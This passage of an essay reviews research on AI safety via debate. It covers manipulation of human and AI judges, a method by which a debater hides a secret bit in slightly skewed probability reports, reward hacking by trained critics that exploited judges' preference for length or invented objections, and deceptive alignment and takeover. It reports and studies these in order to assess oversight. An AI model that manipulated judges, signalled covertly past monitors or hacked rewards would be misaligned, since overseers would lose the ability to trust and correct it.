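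Results for AI judges varied widely between models. When asked directly, with no instruction about what to believe, most models were right more often than people were after a debate. Reading the debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to start from true or false general beliefs, debate significantly helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not the other three large models they tested.

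Larger AI juries were no more accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, and in panels of identical models, judges with the right answer switched more often than judges with the wrong one. Discussion helped panels of seven judges from different models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

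Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. Their AI judges had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so they had less to learn. This may explain why AI judges did better in earlier studies. Khan and colleagues hid the story from their judges, and in the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, AI judges imitating people with different beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy. The new results therefore do not rule out AI judges for questions whose answers they do not already know. However, the new study used simple factual questions, and no experts had checked the statements.

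### Rhetorical tricks

Carro and colleagues did not ask their debaters to exploit particular human weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, did exactly this with 369 people, each of whom judged one AI-written debate about a detective story. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used one of four kinds of manipulation:

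- anchoring, which uses early information to influence how people see later evidence
- verbosity, or making the argument longer
- logical fallacies, such as presenting only two possibilities when there are more
- unnecessary jargon.

Overall, manipulation shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

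It is hard to generalise from the size of the effect because the researchers selected the debates. They first showed each manipulated debate to six AI models, and rewrote it unless at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The result therefore applies to manipulations that had already worked on an AI judge. The result is still relevant to training, which would also favour whatever works on the judge.

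A more serious limitation is that Liu and colleagues did not test whether an opponent can protect the judge by pointing out manipulation. When an audience member at his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* asked whether training models to win would also teach them to manipulate, Julian Michael answered that judges have to rely on the other debater to point this out. But Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulating side's arguments and left the other side's replies unchanged, so the opponent never responded to the manipulation. Some evidence suggests that a response would have helped. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulating side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, these participants may simply have been better judges.

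Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This difference is much larger than the effect of manipulation, but the order of speakers was fixed within each of the four stories. Some or all of the difference could therefore come from two stories being easier than the other two. Running each debate in both orders would show whether speaking order matters and would also protect judges against any bias from it.

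### Steering a judge who reaches the right verdict

A judge who always picks the right answer may still be manipulated. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (September 2026), Holland, Zhu and Xue of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, argue that a debater can usually win with several sets of true arguments and can choose among them to serve some other aim. For example, an AI could correctly argue that a medical treatment is safe using only true facts that also make one manufacturer look good. The opponent would have no false claim to attack, and the verdict would be correct.

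Their mathematical example uses doubly-efficient debate, in which one AI writes out its reasoning and the other may challenge any step. When the outcome of a step is uncertain, the first AI reports a probability. If the second AI objects, the judge estimates the probability from a sample and rejects the report only if it differs from the estimate by more than a set margin. The first AI can therefore shift each report slightly without losing.

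It can pass on the answer to a secret yes-or-no question by reporting slightly high probabilities for yes and slightly low ones for no. One report reveals very little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose that the opponent also check whether reports over several rounds lean consistently in one direction. This check limits the strategy but does not eliminate it, and it gives the judge more work.

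The calculation shows that a debate can carry hidden information, but not that a person would notice it or change any belief because of it, so the broader worry about framing still needs testing on people. If that worry is right, Ngo's lower standard of detecting catastrophes would not remove it. A judge could correctly reject every catastrophic plan while the debaters' choice of true arguments influenced which of the remaining plans the judge preferred.

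## What training by debate achieves, and whether it changes a model's motives

Most of the experiments with human judges tested models that had not been trained to win debates. But debate is a training method, so Ngo's case also depends on how useful the trained system is and whether it is safe.

### Answering questions in a world of agents

Ngo's first point was that an AGI which only answers questions would still be very useful for science and safety research. He thought narrower AI systems could supervise putting new scientific ideas into practice, and that a question-answering system could predict and prevent misbehaviour by agents and help people design safe ones. Even a fairly small lead for safe question-answering systems could therefore be very helpful.

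By late 2026 the leading models work largely as agents that write and run code, use other software and carry out long tasks, rather than as systems that only answer questions. This weakens the safety side of Ngo's argument. He expected question-answering systems to be fairly safe, but a model that answers questions between other tasks may have learned unsafe goals from those tasks, and it has the means to act on them. The change does not refute his claim about usefulness, since people can still ask an agent scientific questions.

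His third point, that people will want to question any AGI about its plans and check its answers with other systems, applies better to agents. He wanted every AGI to have the skills this requires, even if developers relied on some other safety method. For example, a company could ask one model to explain a change to a large program and a second model to look for harm in it. The second model adds protection only if it can find the harm and reports what it finds. Researchers have tested whether models can find harm much more than whether they report it.

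### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Ngo's seventh point, that debate lends itself to experiments, has largely proved correct. In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), he noted that more papers built on debate than on iterated amplification or recursive reward modelling, and he most often recommended debate to newcomers to this area.

Many of these experiments bear on his second point, that debate could make question-answering systems more competitive. In 2021, language models such as GPT-3 understood language well, but it was hard to get specific answers out of them. Developers could train them on human ratings, but rating answers to complex questions takes a lot of human time. Ngo expected debate to reduce that time. Using a weaker AI model as the judge would save even more, if its verdicts are accurate enough.

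Early results with AI judges were mixed. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on subjects including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. But when the judge could see all the relevant information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

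Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for conditions under which debate does help. A stronger model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The same model, acting as critic, then agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Neither side had to defend a position it thought was false. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

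The researchers measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, so a judge could not score well by always giving the same verdict. For the verdict "correct", precision is the share of such verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of correct answers that receive this verdict. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 70 of 100 answers are correct and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 70%, but its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.41.

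| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points, not significant |
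| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |

In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. This pattern is useful for training because the model learns to repeat wrong answers that judges accept, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

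In these pairings the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judge checked much less once a critic was present, tending instead to summarise the critic's disagreement as if it were a witness's testimony. Because the critic's advantage and the judge's checking were lacking in the same two pairings, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Elasky and colleagues also warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

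Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so the judge seems to have gained more from an independent second opinion than from an exchange of arguments. This supports Ngo's suggestion of having one AI check another's answers, but it provides little evidence about the longer debates the theory requires. In a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, cited by Elasky and colleagues, Engels and colleagues found that debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but success fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

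### Training a model against a judge it can fool

A judge that labels answers well may still be a poor source of rewards, since a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Raising the training score without doing the intended task better is called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic prevents reward hacking in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where an AI judge supplies the rewards.

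The Google DeepMind researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems similar to those in a selective American school competition. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they left unchanged. It could solve 66.7% of the validation problems, which the researchers kept out of training. The trained model began slightly below this level but soon exceeded it.

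1. Alice writes a solution ending in a final answer.
2. Bob, the same model with a different prompt, writes a critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides eight separate times whether Alice's answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob receives the rest. If six votes favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.

In the baseline, which left out Bob, reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With debate, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy on the validation problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. A model rewarded using the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that model.

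Two percentage points is a small improvement. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. On tasks without known answers, such as open-ended research, developers cannot see when accuracy has peaked, so they do not know when to stop training.

However, slower learning may explain some of the delay in reward hacking. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, to a quarter of the baseline's. Only about half of each batch trained Alice. Slower learning is probably not the whole explanation, because an extra round of debate offset the faster hacking seen with an even weaker judge. The result also suggests rebuttals may help more in training than they did in the tests by Elasky and colleagues, who did not train their debaters.

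In preliminary runs, the critiques written by Bob, the critic, grew much longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long critiques. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though this sometimes left Bob too little room to explain himself clearly. They think that hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training without restrictions on the players. Yudkowsky described this danger, and here it came from the critic, who was supposed to protect the judge. The word limit stops Bob from exploiting the judge's preference for length, but a more capable critic might find another weakness to exploit within 150 words.

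Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment and had less success. According to Kenton and colleagues, accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections and reward hacking became worse. Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B, which could already solve most of the problems in an easier mathematics dataset, and restricted how much it could reason before answering. A critic that sees mostly correct solutions has few real errors to report, so it may earn more reward by inventing them. The two teams also used different models and training methods, so it is hard to say what caused the difference in results.

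Kenton and colleagues also tried using the true answers to train a critic to convince the judge. The critic improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent and hard to persuade. Like the failures in Elasky and colleagues' study, this suggests that a good critic helps little if the judge responds poorly to criticism.

These experiments give Ngo's second point moderate support. Debate improved a model's answers without anyone rating them, but the gain was small and the training needed careful adjustment. The experiments could measure the gain because they used tasks with answers a computer could check, but this meant they didn't test the kind of question for which people most need debate.

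### Unsafe traits that a model already has

Better answers do not necessarily mean better motives. Ngo's sixth point, about whether a technique would have made humans safer as they evolved, addresses this. He calls it the human relevance test and divides it into four parts:

- whether the technique works with ordinary machine learning, in which a search process such as gradient descent or evolution optimizes a large network, without any deeper understanding of cognition
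- whether it still works for generally intelligent agents
- whether it still works in very complex environments
- whether it works after a long period of earlier training has given the agent unsafe traits.

Ngo thinks that debate passes the first three parts and that most other techniques do not. This seems fair for the first part, since Kenton and colleagues applied debate to an ordinary language model. It is much less certain for the second and third, given obfuscated arguments and judges far less capable than the debaters.

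Ngo finds the fourth part harder. In the human case, the technique would have to remove deeply ingrained goals such as the survival instinct without producing deceptive alignment, in which an agent behaves well during training because that serves its other goals. His doubt about whether debate can do this matters more now that developers build agents, because a model may go through a lot of other training before anyone trains it with debate.

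In one experiment that seems relevant, Kenton and colleagues prompted the model towards misaligned behaviour and then trained it as before. Accuracy still rose, both with and without a critic, so the rewards overcame the prompt. Debate reached a higher peak accuracy, and its judge was harder to fool. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the baseline without a critic hacked it very quickly, but debate did not.

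The experiment shows that rewards can override an instruction to misbehave. Because that instruction was given in a prompt, which does not change the model's parameters, the result does not show that rewards can remove a goal the model acquired in earlier training. Rising accuracy does not rule out deceptive alignment either, since a model with a hidden goal would also have reason to solve mathematics problems correctly if that helped it get through training.

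Researchers often describe this as a gap between outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means that training rewards the right behaviour, and inner alignment means that the trained model has the goals the reward was meant to instil. In the comments on *AGI safety career advice*, one reader argued that debate does nothing about inner alignment, because it assumes the debaters are trying to win. Letting them inspect each other's internals would not help, since they might have no reason to report what they found.

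A defender of debate replied that developers might train one AI to expose deception by another, if they could prevent the two from cooperating. The critic thought this was circular. The critic called preventing cooperation "essentially the entire problem" and argued that anyone who could reliably make an AI do its best to expose deception could already make an AI do what they wanted. An AI trained on a definition of deception might also miss any deception outside it.

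The defender answered that debate only has to align an AI that can then solve alignment for its successor, not work for arbitrarily capable systems: "We need to get to the moon, not to Andromeda." The critic replied that nobody knew when debate would fail, and guessed that it would lead to deceptive alignment at a lower level of capability than some alternatives. New researchers should therefore study the assumptions debate needs rather than design more versions of it.

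The critic seems right that debate cannot guarantee the motive it relies on. But the defender's more modest aim could still be achieved if models become able to do useful alignment research before they become deceptive. None of these training experiments measures which comes first.

A 2025 paper by Buhl and colleagues makes some of the missing assumptions explicit. It sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, in which debate training helps to produce an honest system. As Elasky and colleagues describe it, the argument needs debate to supply a trustworthy reward, and it makes further assumptions about three things:

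- **Convergence.** The theory describes what debaters do at equilibrium, so training has to get close enough to that equilibrium.
- **Exploration.** Training can correct only behaviour that the model tries. If a model never shows an unsafe trait during training, the rewards may leave the trait in place.
- **Obfuscated arguments.** A dishonest debater must not be able to win with an error that its opponent cannot locate.

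Elasky and colleagues tested only whether debate gives a weak judge a more accurate signal. The exploration assumption is closest to the fourth part of Ngo's test, because a deceptively aligned model may avoid the behaviour that training needs to correct.

### Ngo's later views

In 2023 Ngo still listed scalable oversight as one of the three most promising areas of alignment research, along with studying how networks work internally and developing formal theories of advanced AI. He found debate the easiest form of scalable oversight to reason about, but thought people often exaggerated how much it differed from iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling.

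Ngo also asked whether such work would simply make AI more capable. In 2021 he had said it would be great if debate made language models more capable. He was more careful in *AGI safety career advice*, where he thought that helping a model produce answers as good as those it can recognise could turn out well or badly, but that helping it explain correctly to people why an answer is good or bad should definitely count as progress on alignment.

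By 2026 Ngo was much more critical. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, he argues that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities over the previous decade. He calls scalable oversight the "intermediate step" between trying to solve the alignment problem and accepting almost any argument for building AI systems as a safety strategy. Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike, who had each proposed a form of scalable oversight, justified training language models on human ratings as a first step towards the next advance in the field. In Ngo's account, those ratings helped make chatbots commercially successful, but the next advance, to a first approximation, "never came". Companies instead handed more and more of the checking to AI systems. He thinks Anthropic now does this too haphazardly to track reliably whether its models are deceiving it.

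Ngo does not mention his 2021 post in the essay, and he criticises how companies used alignment research more than the reasoning behind debate. But he now sees two of the benefits he claimed for debate differently. He expects most work on grading tasks that nobody can yet verify to produce important training data for current models, but not a reliable way to oversee much more capable ones. In 2021, help with safety research was one of the two main uses he saw for question-answering systems. He now objects to efforts to automate alignment research, because a model that gets better at alignment research will also get better at capabilities research.

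In a note to the essay, Ngo calls debate the only approach to scalable oversight with substantive theoretical results. He has not yet tried to evaluate the work based on complexity theory, but nothing he has seen strikes him as a significant insight, though he says cross-examination comes closest. He is harsher about amplification, and broadly agrees with Yudkowsky that it hides the hard part of the problem in the interactions between the AI helpers.

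The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team disagreed in the comments and outlined a plan that requires each generation of AI not to take over. Ngo replied that developers have no solid signal of how close a system is to taking over, so they could keep believing the plan was working until it failed.
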